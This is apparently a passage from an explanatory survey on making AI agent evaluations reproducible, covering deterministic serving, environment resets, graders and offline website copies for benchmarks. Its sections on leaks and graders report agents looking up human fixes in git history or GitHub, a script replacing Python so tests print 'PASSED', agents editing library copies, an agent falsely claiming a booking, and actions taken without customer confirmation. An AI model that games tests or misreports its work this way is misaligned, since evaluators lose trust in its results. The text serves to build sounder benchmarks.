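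SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has a deterministic mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how it extends repeatability to temperatures above zero by giving each request its own seed. In place of an ordinary random draw, the server adds noise to the scores and takes the highest total:

next token = the *i* with the largest *zᵢ* / *T* + *gᵢ*, where *gᵢ* = −ln(−ln *uᵢ*)

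Each *uᵢ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the server computes from the seed. With noise of this shape, called Gumbel noise, the server selects each token with exactly probability *pᵢ*, so the model's behaviour does not change. The noise depends on the request's seed and not on the rest of the batch, so the same input and seed always give the same token.

LMSYS tested prompts of four lengths in random batches, with 50 trials. One length produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every length produced exactly one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode took 24% to 55% longer, depending on the attention kernel and the length of the texts. The average was 34% for the two kernels that slowed least. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

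A drawback of batch-invariant kernels is that they slow down every request in a batch, including those that do not need repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found that a server with 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required determinism, SGLang's output fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911 by generating tokens in the usual way and checking them afterwards:

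1. The server generates a short series of candidate tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a single pass of fixed size, so that the order of additions is always the same.
3. It keeps the candidates up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there.

The recomputation is fast because the server can process all the candidates in parallel but must generate new tokens one at a time. Mismatches are also uncommon. In the tests where all requests were available from the start, the server regenerated at most 11% of tokens, even when every request was deterministic.

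If every request in a benchmark run needs determinism, LLM-42 no longer benefits from treating requests differently. It was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight such workloads and 6% slower on the other. The prototype also can't reuse saved work from earlier turns of a conversation, which is a more serious limitation for agents. An agent's harness typically resends the whole conversation so far in every round, so the server would have to process all of it again.

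Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. They fine-tuned a small model on school mathematics problems and added a penalty for close scores:

*L* = *L*₀ + λ · max(0, *m* − (*z*₁ − *z*₂))

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary training loss, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two highest scores, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The required gap *m* is twice a near-worst-case rounding effect, since rounding can lower the highest score and raise the second at the same time. Adding the penalty to fine-tuning reduced the share of answers that changed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 from 53.8% to 38.1%. It also reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%, although accuracy fell less with smaller required gaps.

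The penalty made changes rarer, but the remaining ones occurred at gaps of about the same size as before. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems. The method also has a more basic flaw for benchmarking, because it alters the model that the tester wants to measure.

### What hosted models offer

All these methods require control of the server or the model, which users of hosted models do not have. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes a partial substitute that OpenAI introduced in November 2023. Developers could send a seed with each request, and the reply included a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters its serving setup. In its developer guide *Advanced usage*, OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that raising the limit on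 output length generally makes replies less repeatable, even with a seed. This is consistent with the effect of rounding, since each additional token is another point where two outputs can diverge.

By November 2026, OpenAI's technical reference *Create chat completion* listed the seed parameter as deprecated. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects, but a user pointed out in the OpenAI forum post *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that Responses has no seed setting.

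Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, no longer let users choose the temperature freely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings because some values return an error. The previous version, Fable 5.1, returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from many providers. OpenAI still documents temperatures from 0 to 2, with a default of 1, but notes that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

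Fixed model versions are more widely available, though not permanent. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-5.5 dated 23 April 2026 but lists GPT-6 Astra only under an undated name. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, so a benchmark result can become impossible to rerun within two years. Even while a dated version is available, the hardware and batch size used to run it can change.

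A second team that replays a complete record of a conversation may not start from the same context. According to Anthropic, the reasoning that Claude Fable 5.2 produces works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. If the team sends the recorded conversation through an unlinked account, Anthropic's system removes the reasoning before the model receives the request. The request still succeeds, so the team might not notice that the reasoning is missing.

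### The limits of one repeatable trajectory

Suppose an agent runs on a fully deterministic server and attempts 100 tasks, completing each one 60% of the time across different seeds. It might score 57% with one seed and 64% with another. Rerunning either seed would give the same score again, so it would add no information about how often the agent succeeds. The standard deviation across seeds is 4.9 points whether or not the server is deterministic.

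At temperature zero there are no seeds to vary, but small changes to the prompt can have a similar effect. An extra space or a different date changes the model's token scores, and where two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick the other one and the agent may then act differently. Users may also get the model at a different temperature, where its performance can differ. DeepSWE-preview, for example, lost 11 to 15 points at temperature zero.

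*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case against deterministic inference. It argues that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that evaluating one fixed answer hides the rest of the distribution. This is especially dangerous in safety testing. If an agent leaks private data in one trial out of 100, a single deterministic trial will probably miss the leak, and repeating it will only produce the same result.

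In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four language-understanding tasks, using the original questions and three kinds of rewording. They divided each model's accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means rewording did not lower accuracy. Claude scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with one answer at temperature zero, and between 0.85 and 0.91 with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7.

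This comparison is uneven because a vote over ten answers can cancel out occasional mistakes, an advantage unrelated to determinism. A single sampled answer would have been a fairer comparison. The tasks were also short classification problems, far simpler than agent work. The experiment does show that accuracy at temperature zero can drop by about a fifth when only the wording changes, which a benchmark with one fixed wording would not reveal.

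Much of the criticism applies to using a single greedy answer, not to deterministic serving itself. With per-request seeds, a tester can sample ten different trajectories and reproduce each one exactly. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish bitwise determinism, where every output is identical, from distributional reproducibility, where success rates stay stable across seeds, hardware and batches. Comparing agents requires distributional reproducibility. Joshi and colleagues also accept that exact repetition is indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that a software change has not broken anything.

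Exact repetition is most helpful for debugging rare faults. If the refund agent pays a customer twice in one trial out of 50, an engineer without deterministic serving might need dozens of attempts to see the error again.

Determinism helps regression tests most when a change should not affect the model's input. If an engineer reorganises the harness's code, every trajectory should remain identical, and any difference points to a mistake. But if the engineer rewords a tool's description, the prompt changes, and some tasks may switch between passing and failing by chance. Only repeated trials can show whether the success rate has changed.

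Deterministic serving is also slower. At SGLang's average slowdown of 34%, 100 deterministic trials take as long as about 134 ordinary ones, so a tester who only wants to estimate a success rate would do better to run the ordinary trials. Exact repetition is worth the extra time when someone needs to inspect a particular trajectory, but it also requires every tool to return exactly the same text. A new timestamp or temporary file name in a tool result changes the model's input, and the trajectory may diverge from there.

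## Starting every run from the same files, databases and clock

Trials should start from the same state even when testers don't need an exact replay. If an earlier trial has already refunded a customer's kettle, for example, the next agent faces a different task. Testers usually save one state of the environment, give each trial its own copy and delete the copy afterwards.

### A reset, step by step

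For the refund agent, the procedure could look like this:

1. Build an image, a file containing the operating system, the database program and the refund tools, all at fixed versions.
2. Start a copy of the image and load the snapshot, a saved order database. In it, the courier delivered the $64 kettle from order A173 on 2 March 2026, and nobody has yet refunded it.
3. Set the clock to 10:00 on 14 March, 12 days after delivery. Set the world seed, which fixes whatever the environment generates at random, such as the other customers' orders or the moment when a lookup fails.
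4. Run the trial in isolation. The agent can reach the refund tools and the simulated customer, but not other trials, the grader's files or the open internet.
5. Compare the final database with the goal state, which has one $64 refund on order A173 and no other change.
6. Destroy the copy. The next trial begins again at step 2.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gives a precise version of the comparison in step 5. The benchmark has 224 office tasks on replicas of four online services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The grader saves every table before and after the trial and matches rows by primary key, the field that identifies a row. A row with a new key counts as added, a row whose key has disappeared as deleted, and a row with the same key but different contents as modified. Each change must match one the task requires or affect only fields on a list to ignore. Any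 other change fails the trial. The rule applies to the refund agent as follows.

| Change in the database | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New refund of $64 on order A173 | Added row | Required |
| New "last updated" time on order A173 | Modified row | Ignored |
| New refund of $64 on order A174 | Added row | Trial fails |
| New delivery address for the customer | Modified row | Trial fails |

Two scripted trials can reveal many mistakes in such a setup. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) confirmed that for every task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired benchmark of 642 programming tasks, the known solution passes and an empty solution fails. For the shop, one script would issue the correct refund and the other would do nothing. If the correct script passes once but fails on a second run, the reset is probably incomplete.

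### What can still differ after a reset

Generated identifiers and timestamps often differ between trials. If the refund tool gives each refund a random number, one trial might produce R-4821 and the next R-9067, and a grader that requires identical databases would reject at least one of them. Pysklo and colleagues' list of ignored fields solves this for fields such as the time of the last update. But the agent also reads the refund number in the tool's reply, so a tester who wants identical trajectories has to generate the numbers from the world seed or a simple counter, and take the times from the controlled clock.

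A database may also return rows in a different order from run to run unless the query specifies one. The order can change after an update or when several processes share the work. If the customer has bought two kettles, the agent might see order A173 first in one trial and A98 first in another, and then ask about a different purchase. Sorting by date isn't enough when two orders have the same date, so the query should also sort by a unique field such as the order number. The grader should ignore row order when comparing tables.

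Background jobs change data without any action by the agent. For example, a shop's software might close old cases or send queued emails every few minutes. If a job runs during one trial and not another, the agents see different databases. The grader can also read the database before a queued refund has reached it. Designers can switch these jobs off or run them at fixed points on the simulated clock. They can also make the grader wait until the queue is empty.

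Parallel trials can interfere with each other if they share anything. For example, if two trials use the same order database, one agent may refund an order just before the other looks it up. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this by giving each trial its own schema, a separate set of tables within one database server. This uses fewer resources than running a server per trial, though the trials still compete for the same processor and memory.

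When tasks use relative dates, every part of the environment, including the simulated customer, the tools and the harness, needs the same fixed clock and time zone. One task in *Agent-Diff* asks the agent to schedule an event for a meteor shower "this Saturday at midnight", which means a different date each week. A customer may tell the refund agent that the kettle has to go back "tomorrow". If the database uses 14 March but the harness puts today's real date in the prompt, the agent may conclude that the 30-day limit has passed.

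### From a small database to a whole computer

The less state an environment has, the easier it is to reset. The retail part of τ-bench has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders in plain data files, so the harness can reload everything for each trial. Yao and colleagues check both the database and the agent's messages, and a trial must pass both checks. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can only do either the return or the exchange. The agent passes if it changes the database only by returning the bottle and its messages contain both 54.04 and 41.64, the amounts saved under the two options.

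Under Yao and colleagues' definition, a τ-bench trial succeeds only if the final database is identical to the goal, so an extra refund on another order would make the trial fail. This conflicts with Pysklo and colleagues' claim that τ-bench does not check for unrelated changes.

AppWorld replaces the single goal database with tests of the final state. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a paper on agents that generate user interfaces, AppWorld has 750 tasks across nine simulated apps, which agents operate by writing programs that can call 457 functions. The tests check whether the agent completed the task and whether it made unintended changes. They can accept several final states, such as any polite wording of an email, but whoever writes them has to anticipate which changes would be harmful.

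Agents that use a desktop need a much larger snapshot. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, with real programs for spreadsheets, email and browsing. A configuration file names a snapshot to start from, and a script then downloads the task's files, opens programs and arranges windows. Many tasks therefore begin with work already in progress, as they would for a real user. This setup avoids storing a separate snapshot for each of the 369 tasks, which would take gigabytes, much of it unnecessary information about the simulated hardware.

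Because desktop programs store their data in so many forms, Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions to inspect the results. One task's grader reads the browser's cookies to check that the agent deleted those from Amazon. If the right answer changes over time, as a researcher's citation count does, the grader fetches the current value from the web. This keeps the answer key correct, but agents tested in different months still see different pages.

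*LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of older Windows software, starts a fresh virtual machine from a fixed base image for every trial. The machine writes all changes to a temporary layer on top of the image, and the harness discards that layer after grading. Such resets restore the disk contents, but programs may still start at different speeds. *GUI-HARVEST*, for example, found different first screenshots after two clean resets.

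Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, remove timing effects from the site's behaviour by writing the websites themselves. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten synthetic sites, including a shop, a mail program and a housing site. Each site follows a fixed rule:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the current state, *a*ₜ the agent's action and *T* a function with no random element. The same action in the same state therefore always leads to the same next state. When the agent clicks a button, the page passes the action to the underlying model of the site, which computes the new state and redraws the page from it.

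A fixed world seed determines the products, messages or listings for each task. Exactly one item fits the instruction, for example a bag that costs at most $300 and has a rating of at least 3.5. Designers can adjust the difficulty by having the generator add decoys, which look right in the search results but have the wrong seller listed on their own pages. As the number of decoys rose from one to three, the two strongest agents kept about 90% of their success at finding the right item, while the other four lost 26% to 49% of theirs.

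Exact states also make failures easier to diagnose. Three small agents completed between 34% and 37% of tasks, but their failures differed. UI-TARS found the right item in 49.2% of tasks and completed 73.9% of those, while GUI-Owl found it in 43.3% and completed 78.6% of those. Chung and colleagues also compared successful and failed trajectories at the last state they shared. When the failed trajectory went wrong at that state, most agents had usually opened the wrong item's page.

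This control makes the sites less realistic because they have no personalised recommendations, slow-loading elements or content that changes during a visit. Chung and colleagues accept that agents may behave differently on live sites. The models can still vary, since two of the six agents ran on hosted services.

### Clocks that keep running

A frozen clock is enough for testing a refund that takes a few minutes, but not for testing whether an agent meets a deadline or reacts to news. *ARE* (2025) points out that the environment in τ-bench and SWE-bench pauses while the agent works. The paper describes Agents Research Environments, a Meta platform on which simulated time passes and events happen whether or not the agent acts.

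Designers schedule each event at a set time or relative to another event. An event that depends on several earlier ones occurs only after all of them. In one scenario, a user wants the agent to pass on the family's streaming password as soon as the user's mother sends it. The agent asks for the password in the chat app and first looks for the reply there, but the mother's scheduled reply arrives by email, so the agent has to notice this and change its plan. When an agent chooses to wait, the simulation jumps from event to event, so scenarios that would take hours can finish in minutes.

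According to *ARE*, an environment runs deterministically from a fixed starting state and seed. But the agent's actions don't always arrive at the same simulated time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,120 smartphone scenarios on the ARE platform, counts a model's response time as simulated time. If a reply takes four seconds in one trial and forty in the next, an email may arrive after the agent's action in the first trial and before it in the second. The same sequence of actions can then be applied to different states.

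Counting the model's response time can change scores a lot. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Froger and colleagues ran such scenarios in the normal mode and in an "instant" mode that ignores response time. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 0% in normal mode and 34.4% in instant mode, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Both are 2025 models, but any model that takes a long time to respond could miss deadlines in the same way.

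Normal mode shows what a user would experience, but the score depends on how busy the provider's servers are. Froger and colleagues pause the clock during outages and rate limits and correct for the lost time, but ordinary changes in server speed still affect the score. Instant mode is therefore better for comparing how well two agents plan, and normal mode for choosing an agent that has to meet deadlines. Testers who use normal mode should run both arms of a comparison over the same hours.

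### When a snapshot contains the answer

A repeatable snapshot can still make a test invalid if it contains information from after the task's starting date. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed. Each trial starts from the project as it was before the fix, but the git repositories in the benchmark's images also contained later versions, so an agent could look up the human solution.

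*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, confirms this fault in the official images. In a training experiment on uncleaned images, the model Qwen3-32B tended to search for the fixes with commands such as "git log --all", which lists changes from every branch. Newer official images fix the problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which explains how the research group runs the benchmark, describes a similar remedy in which the harness removes all git history after the date of the original bug report and blocks network access.

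The same type of leak later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. Dan and colleagues cleaned the history there too, but an agent with internet access could still get the solutions from GitHub. A leading model copied the official solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those with GitHub blocked. In another test with an open network, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 trajectories. Dan and colleagues now let the agent's machine connect only to the model.

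Leaks like these can also distort a comparison between agents. An agent that tends to search the history will gain more from a leak than one that goes straight to the code, even if both are equally good at programming.

Company records can leak future information in less obvious ways. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) covers tests where an agent answers questions about a business at a particular moment. A single snapshot usually shows the end of the episode, so its records may contain facts from after that moment. Suppose the shop copies its real database in April and sets the clock back to 14 March. The order's notes would stay the same and might already mention the refund of 16 March, which the agent could use as evidence that the customer was entitled to it.

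To avoid this, *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* proposes reconstructing each record as it was at every moment of interest, using fixed rules and a language model. The system does this before testing and saves the differences between moments. During a trial it only looks up the stored result, so the language model adds no variation, but any mistake it made during reconstruction stays in the data.

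### Why the grader needs a clean copy

An agent can change the machine it works on in ways that affect its own grade. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the tests in the same container, or isolated workspace, that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed the danger with a script that replaced the Python program with one that only printed "PASSED". The script received full marks without editing any of the project's code. With the network closed, some real agents also altered stored copies of software libraries, and these edits did not show up among their changes to the project.

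Leftover files can also count against an agent that did nothing wrong. In some trials, temporary files from the agent's use of git caused the tests to run the old code instead of the repaired code. In 44 trials, the hidden tests could not be installed because the agent had edited files that they needed to replace.

The revised harness saves the agent's code changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the original image and runs the tests there. This removes altered programs and libraries, but a forgery in the submitted code can still go undetected. For the refund agent, the equivalent precaution is to read the database with a separate program that runs on a machine the agent can't modify.

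### What the final state shows and misses

Grading by final state suits agents because they can reach the same correct result in different ways. The refund agent may read the policy before or after looking up the order, and may ask the customer one question or three, without affecting the database. A grader that required one exact sequence of tool calls would reject valid alternatives. The final state is also better evidence than the agent's report. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

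The method works less well when a task has several good outcomes. If shop policy allows either a refund or a replacement, a grader with a single goal database will wrongly fail one of them. Yao and colleagues avoid this by wording each task so that only one outcome is correct, but capable agents can find outcomes that the designers didn't foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution.

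A correct final state can also hide harm done along the way. τ-bench can pass a return made without the customer's confirmation, an example of what *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". The agent might also give the customer false information, which leaves no trace in the database. Or it might change the wrong customer's address and then restore it, so the final database looks untouched even if a parcel went to the wrong place in between.

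The grader in *ARE* detects temporary errors of this kind because it checks every action that changes data, not only the final result. It compares these actions with a list of the necessary ones and accepts any order that respects their dependencies. On 450 trajectories labelled by people, its verdicts matched the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model that judged the whole trajectory at once.

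This stricter method also rejects some harmless alternatives. If the list specifies sending a message through one app, an identical message sent through another app fails. The grader also uses a language model to judge free text such as emails, which can bring back some grading noise. The method lets agents read as much as they like, so it would not penalise a refund agent that opened other customers' private records.

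Designers can add separate checks for such rules. Anthropic's example for a refund task requires the database to show a processed refund and a resolved case. It also requires the trajectory to include an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation to the customer. The grader accepts fewer other routes with each call it requires, so it makes sense to include only the steps that the shop's policy requires.

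## Offline copies of websites and search results

Testers can reset a database or virtual machine they control, but not a public website, where other customers can buy the last item in stock and the owner can redesign the checkout without warning. Benchmark designers therefore build offline copies, which vary in how much of the original's behaviour they preserve.

### What goes wrong on live websites

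Answer keys become wrong when website content changes. If a task asks for the cheapest kettle with at least four stars, the correct answer may change overnight. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites two measurements for Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. Within a year, 12% of a sample of tasks had expired, and within two years, nearly half of the original tasks were outdated.

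Many sites also block automated visitors. *WebHarbor* (2026), a paper on rebuilding websites for agent tests, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live sites. In its comparison of three agents on that benchmark, only 139 tasks gave a valid trial for all three. If a tester drops each agent's blocked trials separately, the agents are scored on different tasks, and an agent blocked mainly on hard sites looks better than it is.

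A site may also show different prices in different countries or block foreign visitors, so two teams in different countries can run the same task and get different pages.

Tasks that need an account are even harder to repeat. An agent that buys a kettle on a live site spends real money, and the tester can't erase the order afterwards. Most tasks in live benchmarks are therefore requests for information, as were 128 of those 139 tasks.

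To keep live tasks usable, the WebWalker benchmark relies on volunteers to submit updated answers, while GAIA ties questions to sources from a fixed period, such as January to May 2018, according to *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Testers can also delete expired questions, as *Web$hell* (2026) did with WebWalker's set, keeping 420. A team that does this six months later will probably delete different questions, so its scores will not be comparable with the earlier ones.

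### Saved pages

The simplest copy of a website is a set of saved pages. Mind2Web originally worked this way. At each step, the agent receives a recorded page and predicts the next action, and the scorer compares the prediction with the action a person took.

The pages in an offline copy never change, so the test is easy to repeat. But *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the agent can reach only the states that somebody saved, and that comparing its actions with one recorded sequence ignores other routes to the goal. For example, if the person who recorded the task found a kettle through the category menu, the archive may not contain the search results page.

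Replay systems such as World of Bits and WARC-Bench serve captured content to a browser so that an agent can click through it. Xie, Cai and colleagues note in *WebAnything* (2026) that these systems offer only the interactions that the capture and the replay software cover. For example, if an agent places a new order, producing its total and delivery date requires a working server or a program that imitates one.

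### WebArena: working software filled with real data

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem in WebArena by running complete websites on their own machines. They studied about 200 examples from their own browser histories and chose the four most common types of site: a shop, a discussion forum, a platform for software projects and a system for managing an online store. They built each one from open-source software and filled it with data sampled from real sites. They also added a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Everything runs in containers, and scripts return the sites to a fixed starting state.

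Because real software generates every page, an agent can search for any word, write a post or place an order. In one task, it has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, plan an efficient route and save it in a file on the software platform. The benchmark has 812 tasks, which annotators produced from 241 templates by changing details such as the site or product. The best GPT-4 agent in 2023 completed 14.4% of them, compared with 78.2% for people.

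WebArena's shopping site behaves like a real shop but doesn't reproduce any particular shop that people use. Yuan and colleagues also criticise such environments for having no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays, and argue that scores from them overstate how robust agents are.

### What later audits repaired

A benchmark that uses a frozen website can still contain faulty tasks. According to Miyai and colleagues, about 20% of WebArena's tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. In one, the agent must buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The answer key lists the correct response as saying that the site can't sort by rating and has too many products to check, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed. Such errors mattered little when agents failed most tasks anyway, but they limit the score that a strong agent can reach.

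In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 tasks while keeping the original websites. They clarified instructions, corrected checks that did not match the task, and verified the stored data for tasks that change it. They also replaced the text grader, which often searched for required words anywhere in the answer or used GPT-4 to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. The new grader requires a structured answer and compares values by type, so "Jan" matches "January" without a model's judgement. For the agent they tested, the repairs reduced false negatives (correct work marked as failure) by about 11%.

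The old grader also passed trials it should have failed. The *WebArena-Verified* documentation from ServiceNow, the software company that maintains the repaired benchmark, describes an agent that opens the right page but never reports the data it was asked for. The original grader passed this trial because it checked only the page. The new grader also requires the agent to state what kind of task it performed and return the data, so the trial fails.

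ServiceNow's grader uses the agent's answer and a log of the browser's network requests, so testers can regrade old trials without starting the websites. Each result also includes checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the tasks or the grading program. These help because a benchmark's name doesn't identify its version. For example, the paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but the release page, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), lists 258.

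One drawback of the stricter rules is that the grader requires a particular browser request for some tasks. An agent that works through a site's programming interface never sends that request, even if it achieves the same result, so *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) had to build a separate grading harness.

The structured format can also cause correct answers to fail. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely struggle with it, but Xie, Cai and colleagues tested a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model that passed only 39 of 325 retrieval tasks under strict scoring, and 105 when they ignored formatting errors in the same outputs. They used their own implementation of the harness, so the gap may be smaller in others, but a tester comparing small models should check how many failures come from formatting alone.

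The size of the environment also remained a practical problem after the audits. The original software platform alone takes more than 100 GB. In 2026, ServiceNow released versions of the containers that are up to 92% smaller, but Wikipedia and the map still need separate downloads. *Web$hell* could run only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data would not download.

Human review remains useful even with automatic grading. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) checked all 165 tasks in a selection from WebArena and found a consistent gap between measured performance and what reviewers observed.

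### Rebuilding particular websites

WebArena's approach needs open-source software of the right kind, which doesn't exist for most commercial sites. WebHarbor instead imitates particular websites, including their search, accounts, bookings and checkout. Its 57 contributors built 153 sites with 3,518 tasks in about five months. They did not try to copy whole sites, only what the tasks require:

1. A set of tasks defines which pages, data, actions and lasting changes the copy must support.
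2. A coding agent explores the live site in a browser and builds a local version with its own database and images.
3. The coding agent attempts each task on the copy, finds the first step that doesn't work, adds what is missing, resets the site and tries again.
4. A human reviewer compares the copy with the original and carries out every task. Sites typically need two or three rounds of review, each lasting one to two hours.

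Contributors also add decoys, such as a kettle slightly over the price limit. Human reviewers catch faults that the coding agents overlook. In a pilot, 13 of 26 sites had visual faults, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing.

About 32% of the tasks require a login and 36% change stored data, so the copies cover work that live benchmarks mostly avoid. The copies only approximate interactive maps and live tickers.

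*WebHarbor* also compares copies with originals. Four models attempted tasks on the 15 live sites of the WebVoyager benchmark and on WebHarbor's copies of them.

| Model | Success on live sites (%) | Success on copies (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |

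The four models rank in the same order on the live sites and the copies, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the gaps between them differ. Qwen3-VL-235B leads GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites but by only 1.7 on the copies, a lead that could easily be due to chance. A tester who used only the copies might reasonably conclude that these two models are equally good.

*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores to the absence of outdated content and access restrictions. This is plausible, since changes to the sites had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated. But the live score for Qwen3-VL-4B matches one that the paper reports elsewhere with blocked trials excluded. For that model at least, part of the difference may be due to the copies being simpler than the originals.

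Training results provide indirect evidence that WebHarbor's copies resemble real sites. A small model trained only on these copies completed 81.2% of WebVoyager tasks on live websites, even though its training excluded all 15 of the benchmark's sites. A model with the same starting point that trained on live websites completed 74.1%.

### Automatic copies and invented sites

WebAnything removes most of the human work. Its Explorer–Builder program records a live site's pages, images and responses to each action, then writes a local version. A separate verifier tests a frozen copy of that version and cannot edit its code. When the verifier finds a fault, the Explorer–Builder repairs it if the recorded evidence shows how the feature should behave. Otherwise, the system returns to the live site to collect that evidence. In the copy of the design tool Figma, for instance, the verifier found a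 comment box in the wrong place, the Explorer–Builder moved it, and a second check confirmed the repair.

A separate verifier is needed because the builder tends to approve its own work. In 229 pairs of reports, the builder's checks passed 219 times, while the verifier found discrepancies in 39 cases. Recorded model costs averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and other expenses. Bot detection and other barriers still hinder construction. Of the 85 sites with construction records, 59 passed, and the source site blocked the work on 15.

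Xie, Cai and colleagues compared their copies of five websites with WebHarbor's. They measured appearance on 14 saved page states and functionality with 30 interaction tests.

| Check | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity to the original (1 = identical) | 0.924 | 0.808 |
| Overlap with the original's text (1 = identical) | 0.854 | 0.262 |
| Page states where blind reviewers found it more faithful overall | 12 | 0 |
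| Interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The reviewers judged the other two page states equal. WebAnything's copies look more like the originals, but WebHarbor's do slightly more of what the tests require. The interaction tests matter more for testing whether an agent can complete a checkout. The text comparison is less reliable than it appears, because the originals and copies ran under different JavaScript settings.

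Neither project has shown that it can cheaply keep copies up to date as the originals change. Copyright is another obstacle. A faithful copy contains a company's images, fonts and branding, and a benchmark designer without permission to distribute them may be unable to give other teams the same test environment.

WebForge generates new websites instead of copying existing ones. One model drafts a task and a second corrects it. A generation agent then builds the site using real product information, images and news text. A refinement agent fixes faults and adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and simulated network delays. A validation agent then follows the planned solution in a real browser and accepts the task only if it reaches the expected answer within 50 steps. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed.

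Each WebForge site is a set of static files, so testers can open it without running a server. The browser stores the contents of a shopping basket or a submitted form. When a task requires actions, the page computes a code from the agent's choices, and a wrong choice produces a false code. The agent reports the code as its answer.

The sites have no originals on which to run the same tasks and compare scores. The validation step may also make the benchmark easier, because it discards any task that the validation agent can't complete, including some that a better agent might have solved.

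### Testing more than one design

Every offline copy of a website freezes one design, and an agent that does well on it may fail after a redesign. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests this with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Most of the designs imitate different eras of the web and draw on pages saved by the Internet Archive. Early versions may have the search box at the bottom of the page or lack a table of contents, while a modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and task goals stay the same, so only the design changes.

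The table shows how often Qwen-3 VL 8B, an open-weight model, succeeded with two kinds of input. HTML is the code behind the page, and a marked screenshot is an image with labels on the parts the agent can use. Version 1 is the oldest, version 5 represents current design, and version 6 is plain and minimal.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
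| Marked screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |

With screenshots, the agent's best and worst scores across versions differ by 18.8 points. In a benchmark frozen at version 1, the agent would appear to hardly work with screenshots, while at version 4 its scores with the two kinds of input would be only about three points apart.

The 7.4-point spread with HTML is much weaker evidence. Each score comes from 103 test goals and three runs, and chance alone could produce a spread of as much as six points among six equally hard versions.

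Training on one design can make an agent more dependent on it. After training on version 1, the smaller Qwen-3 4B scored 23.0% on that version but 9.7% on version 5, down from 18.8% before training. When Ishmam and Marino trained it on versions 1 to 5, it scored 29.7% on version 6, which was not used in training, up from 23.0% untrained. All the models they tested were small, and stronger ones may perform better after a redesign. People succeeded at least 97% of the time on every version.

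### Replacing a live search engine

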